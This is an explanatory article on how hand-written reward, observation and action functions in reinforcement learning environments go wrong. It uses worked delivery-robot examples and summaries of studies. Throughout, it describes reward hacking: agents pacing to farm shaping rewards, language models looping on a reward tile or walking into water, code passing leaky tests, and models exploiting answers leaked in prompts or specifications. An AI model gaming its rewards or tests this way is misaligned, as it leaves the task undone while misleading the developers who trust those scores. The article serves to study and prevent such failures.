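# Errors in hand-written reward and observation design for reinforcement learning environments

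## What does the designer of a reinforcement learning environment write by hand, and what counts as an error?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Everything the agent acts on is its environment, which might be a simulated warehouse, a video game or a folder of source code with a set of tests. The learning algorithm usually comes from a library, but the designer often has to write the code that determines what the agent sees, what its outputs do and what earns reward. Mistakes in that code often raise no error message, and the agent then learns something other than what the designer wanted.

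### The learning problem in words and symbols

Agent and environment interact in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which is a full description of the situation at that moment. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a number, the reward. One attempt at the task, from a starting state to an ending, is an episode. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π, and learning means changing the policy so that it earns a higher return. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

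G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives twenty steps from now counts for about 8.2. The value of a policy, J(π), is its average return.

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) write as a tuple (S, A, T, R) in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking a in s. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

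This model assumes that the agent always knows the state, but often it can't. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes make a corridor look like a corner. A partially observable Markov decision process handles this by adding a set of possible observations, Ω, and an observation function, O, which gives the probability of each observation after each action and resulting state. An agent that maps its latest observation straight to an action will do the same thing in every place that looks the same, so an agent generally needs some memory of what it has seen and done.

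### One step of a delivery robot

Take a delivery robot on a grid of five rows and five columns. It starts in the top-left cell, the door is in the bottom-right cell, and a parcel lies in a random cell other than the door. The designer wants the robot to carry the parcel to the door and put it down there within 50 steps. That is the intended objective: what the designer wants done, whether or not the code expresses it. The robot has six actions, namely four moves, "pick up" and "put down", and γ is 0.99. The designer might write this:

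```
apply_action(state, action):             # action function
    new = copy(state)
    if action is a move and the target cell is on the grid:
        new.robot = target cell
    if action is "pick up" and new.robot == new.parcel:
        new.carrying = true
    if action is "put down":
        new.carrying = false
    if new.carrying:
        new.parcel = new.robot
    return new

delivered(state):
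    return state.parcel == DOOR and not state.carrying

reward(old, new):                        # reward function
    r = -0.1                             # every step costs a little
    if new.carrying and not old.carrying:
        r = r + 1                        # bonus for picking up
    if delivered(new):
        r = r + 10
    return r

observe(state):                          # observation function
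    if state.parcel is within 2 cells of state.robot:
        seen = state.parcel
    else:
        seen = "unknown"
    return state.robot, state.carrying, seen

terminated(state):                       # termination rule
    return delivered(state)
```

The pickup bonus is an example of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning towards a rare final one. A single training step then runs as follows.

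1. The policy takes the latest observation and produces an action.
2. The action function turns that output into an effect on the state.
3. The reward function compares the old state with the new one and returns a number.
4. The termination rule checks whether the new state ends the episode, and a separate counter stops the episode after 50 steps.
5. The observation function turns the new state into what the agent sees next.

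The learning algorithm collects many such steps and adjusts the policy towards actions that led to higher returns. The intended objective influences this process only through the hand-written functions.

The reward, observation and action functions make up the interface. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for a pair (φ, R) of observation mapping and reward function. The action function is easy to leave out because the formal model has no symbol for it. The model represents part of it in A, the available actions, and part in T, their effects.

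Most current code organizes this work in a standard form. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the widely used library of that name, in which the method `reset` starts an episode and the method `step` carries out items 2 to 5 above. The library also offers a version with separate observation, transition, reward and terminal functions. The first three correspond closely to symbols in the formal model, but the classical tuple has no terminal function because theory often lets episodes run forever.

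In Gymnasium, an episode terminates when it reaches a state that ends the task, such as the parcel being at the door, and is truncated when time runs out first. The difference matters because the learning algorithm estimates how much reward is still to come. That estimate should be zero after termination, but after truncation it should be whatever the final state would have been worth had the episode continued. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a newer library, follows the same convention, and its `step` returns an observation, a reward, separate flags for termination and truncation, and a slot for extra information.

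### Design errors, coding errors and deliberate choices

If a trained robot behaves oddly and a colleague opens the file to find out why, she may be looking at any of three things.

An error may be in the design, meaning that the code correctly implements the rule the designer chose, but the rule is wrong. The bonus for picking up a parcel may be an example. The designer chose to reward every pick-up and the code does so, but a robot can earn the bonus again by putting the parcel down and picking it back up.

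Or it may be a coding error, where the code doesn't do what the designer meant. For example, if the reward function tests `delivered(old)` instead of `delivered(new)`, the robot never receives the 10, because the episode ends at the moment of delivery and no step ever begins in a delivered state. This is a silent error, meaning that the program still runs and training proceeds without warning.

Finally, a deliberate choice can look like an error. The observation function hides the parcel whenever it is more than two cells away. This is correct if the real robot has a short-range sensor, even though it makes the task harder for no reason visible in the code. Published environments contain many such choices. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) trains a language model to act in grid-like environments, with a total reward that includes a penalty of 0.5 for each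 invalid action and another that grows as a response lengthens from 180 to 200 tokens. The length penalty is there to keep the model's text well formed, but a reader who did not know that could easily mistake it for a leftover from another project.

Coding errors often leave evidence in the code. The delivery bonus that tests the old state can never be awarded, and few people deliberately write a branch that never runs. A variable name, a comment or another function may also contradict the faulty line.

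Nobody can tell a design error from a deliberate choice by reading the code alone, because an error is a mismatch between the code and what the designer wanted. Suppose two designers write identical files that limit the agent's view to two cells. One has a robot with a short-range sensor, so the limit is correct. The other has a ceiling camera that covers the whole grid, and she set the limit because she misremembered the equipment, so it is an error. A checker that reads only the file must give both designers the same answer, so it will be wrong about one of them.

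Towers and colleagues give an example that works the same way, although they use it to explain the difference between termination and truncation. An agent drives a fixed number of laps. If the finish line counts as termination, the agent should drive as fast as it can, even if it would crash just past the line. If the finish line counts as truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, a little slower and more safely. Either rule could be a mistake, depending on whether the designer wanted the agent to win the race or to be able to keep driving.

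A reviewer needs evidence of intent from outside the code. The reward function is itself some evidence, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) cites research that treats it as a possibly imperfect observation of what the designer was trying to communicate. A written description of the task is better evidence if it is precise. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 66 papers that apply reinforcement learning to computer security, warn that rewards matching a description such as "rewards for attack detection with penalties for false positives" can lead to very different behaviour depending on the relative sizes of the rewards and penalties. It also helps to have a test of success that is separate from the per-step reward. In one such test from Jaswal and colleagues, a robot arm succeeds if its average distance from a moving target stays below 2 cm, whatever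 reward it collected on the way. Whoever writes such a test can also get it wrong.

### Reward hacking and hackable proxies

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that fails the intended objective. The term describes what the agent does. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal basis by asking what must be true of a reward function for this to be possible at all. They compare two functions, the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, and the proxy, which is what the agent optimises. Write J₁ and J₂ for the values of a policy under the two. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

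J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from one policy to the other can increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean any selection of three rooms: attic, bedroom and kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy also gives nothing for the bedroom, it becomes hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2). Roughly, a designer can leave details out as long as all the omitted ones together matter less than any single one that remains.

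Even that much tolerance depends on the robot having only a few fixed policies. Let it act at random, and the proxy that omitted only the kitchen fails too. Cleaning the attic half of the time is worth 0.5 on both counts, while cleaning the kitchen is worth 0 on the proxy and 1 in truth. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. If the set of policies has any "volume", so that one can nudge the action probabilities in every direction and stay inside it, then two unhackable reward functions must either rank all the policies identically or include one that gives every policy the same value. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second possibility. The theorem allows both.)

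The proof is easiest to follow for policies that may toss a weighted coin at the start of an episode. Take an unhackable pair in which neither function is constant, a policy that is best under both functions, and another that is worst under both. By tossing a weighted coin to choose between these two policies, the agent can match any third policy's value under J₁, and with a possibly different weight it can match that policy's value under J₂. If the two weights differ, a coin weighted halfway between them gives a higher value than the third policy under one function and a lower value under the other, which would make the pair hackable. The weights must therefore agree for every policy, so the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

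When the set of policies is finite, there is almost always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a small condition that the original theorem left out. But agents trained with neural networks usually choose actions with adjustable probabilities, so their set of possible policies is infinite and the less favourable result applies.

A reward function can be hackable without containing an error. The delivery robot's small penalty per step makes its reward function hackable, because a fast policy that occasionally fails to deliver can score higher than a slow one that never fails, but few designers would call that penalty a bug. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts policies that no training run is likely to find.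 *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser definition. It requires a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs only if the policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is more useful for debugging an environment, although it still requires knowing the true reward.

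### What a training curve measures

The usual sign that training works is a plot of return against time that climbs and then levels off. The designer's own reward function determines that return, so a rising curve shows that the algorithm is getting better at whatever the function rewards, even if the function is wrong. The delivery robot that never receives its reward of 10 can still improve its return by collecting the bonus for picking up. McFadden and colleagues describe a network defence policy that locks every user account. The policy scores well under a badly chosen reward but has no practical value.

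The designer needs a second curve that tracks the intended objective to see the problem. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments from 2018 and 2022 in which the proxy reward and the true reward rose together for a while, until the true reward suddenly collapsed and the proxy kept rising. Comparing the curves early would have missed the problem. In the 2022 experiments, by Pan and colleagues, training on deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

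A less dramatic version occurs when language models are trained on programming tasks. A program called a verifier decides whether each attempt earns reward, often by running a set of tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on the original, fairly weak tests for a collection of short Python tasks with training on a stricter set. For one family of models, an audit covered every solution that the weak tests rewarded and the stricter ones rejected. About half of these solutions were in fact wrong, but had counted as successes on the training curve.

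Errors in the observation function can also go unnoticed when the learning curve looks healthy. McFadden and colleagues retrained an agent that searches web applications for a common type of vulnerability. Its observation function gave several different situations the same description, yet the agent still found 75.2% of the vulnerabilities on average, a result that would not suggest a broken environment. With distinct descriptions, it found 85.3%. The confidence intervals over 20 runs overlap widely, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

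A flat learning curve does not prove that the design contains an error. Jaswal and colleagues gave agents the simulator's raw observations and rewarded them only for success, which is as close to the intended objective as a reward can get. Training still failed on four of five tasks because the agents succeeded too rarely to learn.

The agent's behaviour sometimes reveals errors that the curve can't show. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports on a large training run whose developers audited their environments beforehand. They kept auditing during the run, using records of what the agents did, and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories before the run ended.

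## How do hand-written reward functions go wrong?

Hand-written reward functions go wrong in several common ways, and the delivery robot can illustrate most of them.

### Common mechanisms

The simplest mistake is to leave out something that matters, so that it has no effect on the reward. The delivery robot's reward function has no term for damage, so a robot that drops parcels at the door gets the same reward as one that sets them down gently. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function that rewards progress towards the destination and ignores the passenger. A car that learns from it may accelerate and brake violently.

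Wrong weights are harder to spot. Suppose the designer adds a penalty for breaking the parcel, and a shortcut saves 15 steps but breaks one parcel in five. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and no discounting, the shortcut avoids 1.5 in step penalties. If the penalty for a breakage is 5, the shortcut loses an average of 1 per trip to breakages, so it earns more reward than the long way round. If the penalty is 10, the average loss is 2, and the long way round earns more. Both reward functions account for speed and breakage, and which is right depends on how many broken parcels the designer would accept.

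Designers often can't measure what they want, so they reward a proxy that usually correlates with it. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 10 each time a scanner at the door registers a parcel. Early in training, the robot triggers the scanner only when it delivers a parcel, so scans and deliveries rise together. Once it learns to carry a parcel past the scanner and out again, scans can increase without more deliveries.

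Intermediate rewards cause trouble when the agent can collect them repeatedly, as with the bonus for picking up a parcel that the robot has just put down. They can also add up to more than the reward for success. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer that is rewarded for scoring and for getting the ball, and ends up receiving more reward for touching the ball than for scoring. The delivery robot would have the same problem if it received a bonus on every step for keeping the parcel level. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of b per step is worth 100b if it continues forever. Delivering from five squares away is worth about 9.6 and ends the bonus, so if b is much above 0.1, the robot does better by holding the parcel forever.

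Discounting can spoil rewards that would otherwise work. Suppose a robot gets a penalty of 0.1 for the energy used in each move, no penalty for standing still, and a reward of 10 for making a delivery at a door. Without discounting, the trip is worthwhile from any distance below 100 squares. With γ = 0.99, the robot does better to stay parked if the door is 70 or more squares away, because discounting shrinks the delivery reward at the end of the trip more than the penalties that come earlier.

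The rule for ending an episode can interact with the reward in a similar way. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models to cross a small grid representing an island. Each step subtracted 1 from the score, and reaching either the goal or the surrounding water ended the episode. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. Doing so early scored higher than wandering without finding the goal, although reaching the goal would have scored far higher than either.

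### The robot that never delivers

A simplified delivery robot illustrates the problem with repeated rewards. The robot already carries the parcel, starts five squares from the door and delivers automatically on arrival. The designer worries that it will rarely reach the door by chance, so she gives it a reward of 1 for each move closer, 0 for each move away and 10 on delivery. The discount factor is 0.99.

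A robot that walks straight to the door earns 1 on each of five moves and 10 on the last of them:

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + 10γ⁴ ≈ 4.90 + 9.61 = 14.51

A robot that steps closer, steps back and repeats this forever earns 1 on every other move:

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²) ≈ 50.25

Pacing yields more than three times as much reward as delivering, so a better learning algorithm will more reliably produce a robot that paces.

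A time limit doesn't solve this. If the episode stops after 50 steps and nothing afterwards counts, pacing still earns 19.85. The robot can earn more, about 27.8, by walking up to the door, stepping back and forth beside it, and delivering on step 49. This robot would pass a test that checked only whether the parcel arrived, even though it wasted 44 steps.

The result also depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.95, direct delivery returns 12.67 and endless pacing returns 10.26, so a designer who tested the reward function at that value would see a robot that works. If she later raised γ to 0.99 to make the robot plan further ahead, it would start pacing even though the reward function hadn't changed.

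A well-known case of this error comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An early reward function rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles (original account included in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

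### Potential-based shaping

The obvious fix is to subtract 1 from the robot's reward each time it moves away. Pacing then returns only 0.50. The return is still above zero because each gain comes one step before the loss that offsets it, so discounting shrinks the loss slightly more.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of this repair. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that gives each state a number, with higher numbers for more promising states. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

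F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over an episode of T steps, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the episode never ends, the factor γᵀ shrinks the last term towards zero. If the episode terminates, the designer must set the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) is left. It depends only on where the agent starts, so the shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

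For the delivery robot, let the potential be minus the distance to the door. Moving from five squares away to four earns 5 − 0.99 × 4 = 1.04, and moving back costs 0.95. The potential at the start is −5, so the shaping adds exactly 5 to the return of both policies:

| Policy | Reward for delivery only | Plus 1 per move closer | Plus potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct delivery | 9.61 | 14.51 | 14.61 |
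| Pacing forever | 0 | 50.25 | 5.00 |

The robot still gets a reward for every step towards the door, but it can't build up reward by going round in circles, because whatever route it takes back to the same state, it loses what it gained.

The condition on final states is easy to overlook. In this example the potential at the door is already zero. Suppose the designer instead uses 20 minus the distance, and the robot can fall down a stairwell six squares from the door, which terminates the episode. The starting potential is 15. If the robot falls on its first step, the shaping contributes 0.99 × 14 − 15 = −1.14, but if it wanders forever, the shaping contributes −15. The fall scores much higher, although the robot delivers nothing in either case. Setting the potential to zero at the bottom of the stairs makes both scores −15. If a time limit truncates the episode rather than terminating it,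 the potential should keep its normal value.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless designers know more about the environment, they can safely change the rewards only by multiplying them all by a positive constant or adding a potential-based term. Any other change may make a worse policy optimal. The bicycle's reward for riding towards the goal was not potential-based, and Ng and colleagues trace several well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards of this kind.

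Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, but it is guaranteed only to preserve which policies are best. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for certain algorithms that estimate the return from each action in each state, a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its estimates. A poor potential therefore wastes time, as a poor first guess would, but does not change what the agent should eventually do.

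*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 comparison on a humanoid robot, found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, but that errors in the scale of the reward terms did much less harm. The method also preserves any mistakes in the original reward. If that reward has no penalty for breaking parcels, the shaped version will rank careless and careful robots in the same wrong order.

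### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Few designers of driving agents seem to use the safe form of shaping. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and judged that 13 used shaping, for instance by rewarding the car for staying near the middle of the lane or penalising it for changing lanes. Such terms can do harm. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

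"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" studied ten papers in depth, largely through correspondence with their authors. Eight used reward shaping, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. One did report, though, that its agents missed the best line around a racetrack partly because the reward function kept them in the centre.

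The review produced eight checks for reward functions. A function that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | Sign of a problem | Example with the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The function rewards a way of behaving, with no guarantee that the best policies stay the same | 1 for each move closer |
| Preference ordering | People agree that one outcome is better, but the function ranks it lower | Pacing scores above delivery |
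| Risk tolerance | The function favours a gamble that people would refuse | The shortcut wins although it breaks one parcel in five |
| Learnable loophole | A trained agent has a bad habit that the function rewards | The robot puts the parcel down and picks it up again |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that matters has no term | No penalty for damage |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome | Separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
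| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the function until the agent behaves | Changing the pickup bonus after each training run |
| Incomplete description | The write-up omits the reward, termination rule, discount factor or length of a step | No mention of the 50-step limit |

A reviewer can compare preferences on paper by picking two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way, adding up the reward each would earn, and checking that the better outcome scores higher. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They had enough information to do this for nine of the ten papers. They left out discounting because they regard it as part of the learning method, not the task. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher than staying parked.

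Designers can easily write a reward function that accidentally scores a crash above staying parked. Suppose a car earns 1 for every 10 metres of progress and loses 50 for a collision. On a two-kilometre trip, a crash at the halfway point scores 100 − 50 = 50, and staying parked scores 0. The reward for 500 metres of progress offsets the penalty, which may have looked large when the designer chose it.

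The two functions that passed failed a finer version of the test, which asks how much risk a function would accept. Take the same car and raise the collision penalty to 1,000. A crash halfway now scores −900, staying parked 0 and a completed trip 200. Driving is exactly as good as staying parked when the probability p of completing the trip satisfies

200p − 900(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p ≈ 0.82, or 4.5 completed trips for every crash. Each crash also covers half a trip, so the function approves of any car that drives at least 10 km per collision.

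Knox and colleagues converted all nine functions to kilometres per collision in this way and compared them with estimates for human drivers. None of the functions required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American of 16 or 17. A car could crash about 2,000 times as often as such a driver and still be acceptable under the strictest function. Their estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, but even a tenfold error would not change the conclusion. One of the nine papers was about a racing game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

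A designer might keep crash penalties mild on purpose, because an agent that has barely started to learn crashes constantly, and large penalties may teach it that staying still is safest. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but don't think it justifies a permanently lenient reward. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves.

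Eight research groups described how they designed their reward functions for driving, and all of them used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, and changed the weights or the terms until the agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the published functions, perhaps because this process had already removed the obvious ones. They worry that trial and error fits the function to one algorithm, one length of training and one set of test conditions, and that nobody knows how the function will behave under others. They consider the method acceptable for adjusting a shaping term that the designer keeps separate, or when watching the agent changes what the designer wants.

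The review is from 2021 and covers a small number of papers in one field, so it doesn't show how common these faults are in other fields or today.

### What changes when the agent becomes more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately faulty proxy rewards across four simulated tasks: road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They sorted the proxies into three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes the right concerns but weights them wrongly. A proxy with an ontological error measures a different quantity from the intended one, such as average speed instead of journey time. A proxy with a scope error measures too small an area or period. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

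In one task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short journeys, but the reward function rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway, which were far more numerous, no longer had to slow down, but the cars on the ramp never completed their journeys.

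Pan and colleagues call a sudden change like this a phase transition. Four of the nine proxies showed one when they varied the size of the networks by a factor of a hundred or more. Testing the speed reward on a small network would not have revealed the problem. The proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most cases, so checking their correlation would not have revealed it either.

Only one of the four misweighted proxies lowered the true reward, whereas three of the four ontological errors and the single error of scope did. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. An agent rewarded for the right quantities in slightly wrong proportions still gains something by doing well on all of them, while the agent on the ramp gained nothing by letting its passengers arrive.

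These experiments used small networks trained from scratch. Çağatan and Zhao ran a similar comparison in 2026 with language models, using text versions of a set of simple grid worlds from 2017. In one of them, Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a small circuit. It earns reward when it moves onto an arrow tile in the right direction, and a score hidden from the agent measures whether it is going round the track.

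After training, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stepped on and off a single arrow tile, much like the pacing robot. Their observed reward reached about 22, while their hidden score ended near 0 out of a possible 50 or so for completing laps. Before training, the same models had scored near the minimum on both measures, so training created the gap.

A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task. Its hidden score was 48.4, but its observed reward was only 24.1. A designer who looked only at the observed reward would see little difference between this model and those that don't do the task, which got 22.

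Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to a lack of exploration, since the training runs never produced a full lap for the algorithm to reinforce. A standard technique for making a model's choices more varied did not help. The two observed scores were close, which suggests that the reward function may also have given a model little incentive to continue even if it had tried a full lap.

The prompts described the grid and the available actions but not the goal, so ambiguity might explain some of the failure. In a separate test without training, Çağatan and Zhao told another large model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half of what the Thinking version scored without that instruction.

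Failure is less consistently related to capability here than in the traffic task. All the trained models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, fell into the same loop, and the largest reasoning model, which was not trained on this reward, did best. More capability can help an agent find a loophole, but it can also help a language model guess what the designer wanted.

### Which errors matter

A mistake in a reward function does not always change which policy is best. The theorem about potential-based shaping covers changes that are safe in every environment, but in any particular environment many other changes are harmless too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem to the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies. For example, the delivery robot's bonus for moving closer is not potential-based at any size,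 but at 0.2 per move direct delivery is still the best policy, with a return of 10.59 against 10.05 for pacing. Pacing becomes the better policy only when the bonus is slightly larger.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) examines more directly how errors affect agents that learn from a reward, and *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse et al., 2026) does the same for agents that plan.

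Six and colleagues had a language model write programs that simulate environments, and a planning algorithm used each program to choose actions. The environments were small enough that the researchers could compare each program with the true environment in every possible state.

In one environment, a gripper stacks blocks in three columns. In the true environment, nothing happens when the gripper tries to move past the last column, but some of the programs moved it to the column at the other end. This single mistake affected one in six combinations of state and action, and all 11 test episodes that used a program with this mistake scored zero. The 19 episodes with a correct program scored 0.257 on average, almost the same as the 0.259 that the planner achieved with the true environment.

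The second environment was a grid containing lava. In the true version, the agent can step into the lava, which ends the episode with no reward. Five of the ten runs ended with a program that made it impossible to enter the lava. These programs were wrong in thousands of places, but all five runs still succeeded, with an average of 0.457, similar to the 0.514 for the correct programs.

An error that overvalues a bad action makes a planner fail only if that action ends up ranked above all the others. A planner avoids lava whether stepping into it ends the episode or does nothing, so it makes the same choices with either program. The faulty block program, however, creates a false shortcut to the far column, and the planner keeps trying to take it.

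This rule works for a planner, which compares actions using a finished model. An agent that learns by trial and error can get stuck long before it finds the best action. Shang and colleagues analyse this for policy gradient methods, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of their model, the score that determines how likely the agent is to produce an output y changes at a rate of

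π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the current probability of the output, r(y) its reward and V the average reward at that moment. An output gains ground if it beats the average, but it gains slowly if the agent rarely produces it.

Suppose a perfect answer gets a reward of 1 and the model produces it 1% of the time, a mediocre answer gets 0.8 and appears 30% of the time, and everything else gets −1. The average reward is −0.44. Training raises the model's logit for the perfect answer at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and its logit for the mediocre answer at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as fast. The model soon produces little except the mediocre answer. It can then stay there for a very long time because its answers have almost no variation to learn from.

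Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well. Only the perfect answer now scores above the average, so the model moves straight towards it and training is faster than it would have been without the error. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the perfect answer is rare enough at the start.

Errors in the reward can be classified by their effect on training. Giving a bad output more reward than the best one encourages reward hacking. A moderate reward for a bad output can also do harm if the model produces that output often, because training may stall there. Something very similar happened to the models that walked into the water, since drowning was a poor result but much easier to reach than the goal. Other errors make almost no difference, such as a wrong reward for an output the model hardly ever produces, or a wrong reward that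 is below the average at the start of training. The exception is an error that underrates the best output.

A reward change can slow training even if it preserves the ranking of policies, which is the criterion used in shaping theory, and a change that alters the ranking can be harmless or even useful. Whether an error matters therefore depends partly on what the agent already tends to do, which a reviewer can't determine from the reward function.

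The proofs rest on strong simplifications, including a single prompt, exact gradients and a model much simpler than a neural network. Shang and colleagues therefore tested the idea on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to write answers that satisfied two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward function gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both reward functions tended to work. In some cases with one easy and one hard constraint, however, partial credit taught both quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the model's starting probabilities of satisfying each constraint don't by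 themselves determine which reward function will work.

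## How do observation and action functions go wrong?

An agent with a good reward function can still fail if it receives the wrong observations or its outputs don't have the effects the designer expects.

### Leaked answers

An information leak is an observation that contains the answer, or anything else the agent should not have or will lack when deployed. Suppose an agent must open one of two doors. A coin toss decides which door is correct, and a light points to the correct one 80% of the time. Opening the correct door earns a reward of 1, and opening the other earns 0. The code stores the answer as 0 for left and 1 for right, and the observation function returns the whole state, including that number.

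The agent soon learns to open whichever door the number indicates, and it scores 1.0. It has no reason to use the light because the number already gives it the answer. When the agent is deployed, nobody knows the answer in advance, so the software fills the blank field with 0, which indicates the left door. The agent now opens the left door every time and is right half of the time. An agent trained without the field has to learn to use the light instead.

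| Training observation | Score in training | Score in use |
|---|---|---|
| Light and answer field | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Light only | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A designer who compared the two training scores would pick the worse agent. Real cases can be milder, because a neural network that learned to use the light early in training may still depend on it somewhat. If a blank had its own code instead of 0, the agent might use the light instead and score closer to 0.8.

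In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately leaked information into a simulated robot's observations. The robot learned by imitating an expert, without a reward. It saw early on where to grasp an object and where to place it, and had to remember both. When later observations also revealed the placement, success rose from 0.59 to 0.96 and the robot's actions came closer to the expert's, so the usual measures would have counted the leak as an improvement. In one version of the leak, 11 of 15 policies placed the object correctly without keeping the placement cue in memory. None of the 166 successful policies trained on clean observations did so.

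When the agent is a language model, its observation is text, and any part of that text can reveal the answer. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) describes an environment in which a model debugs failed training jobs on graphics processors (GPUs). The model reads a broken configuration and log excerpts, then names the fault and corrects the settings, and a program gives partial credit for each part of the answer. An early version leaked answers through metadata in the prompt, so a keyword heuristic that did no diagnosis scored a perfect 1.000. After Sagtani and Garg corrected the environment, the same heuristic scored 0.296, while GPT-4.1-mini, a mid-range language model, scored 0.676.

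Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, found a task specification that leaked the answer. Tan trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets its formal specification. The model filled in an empty method and earned full reward if the result verified. Average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then read the model's answers to the five held-out prompts that the training run had logged. One task was to compute the remaining area of a farm, and its specification defined a helper function that computed it. The model called the helper and returned the result, which gave a valid proof without the model working out the calculation itself.

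Five prompts are too few to tell how much of the improvement came from leaks. Tan then filtered a larger collection of tasks, using another language model to rate each one for leakage, difficulty and faithfulness to its description. About half of the tasks remained, and held-out reward peaked at 0.247 in a new training run on them. The remaining tasks were also harder, so leakage can't account for the whole difference.

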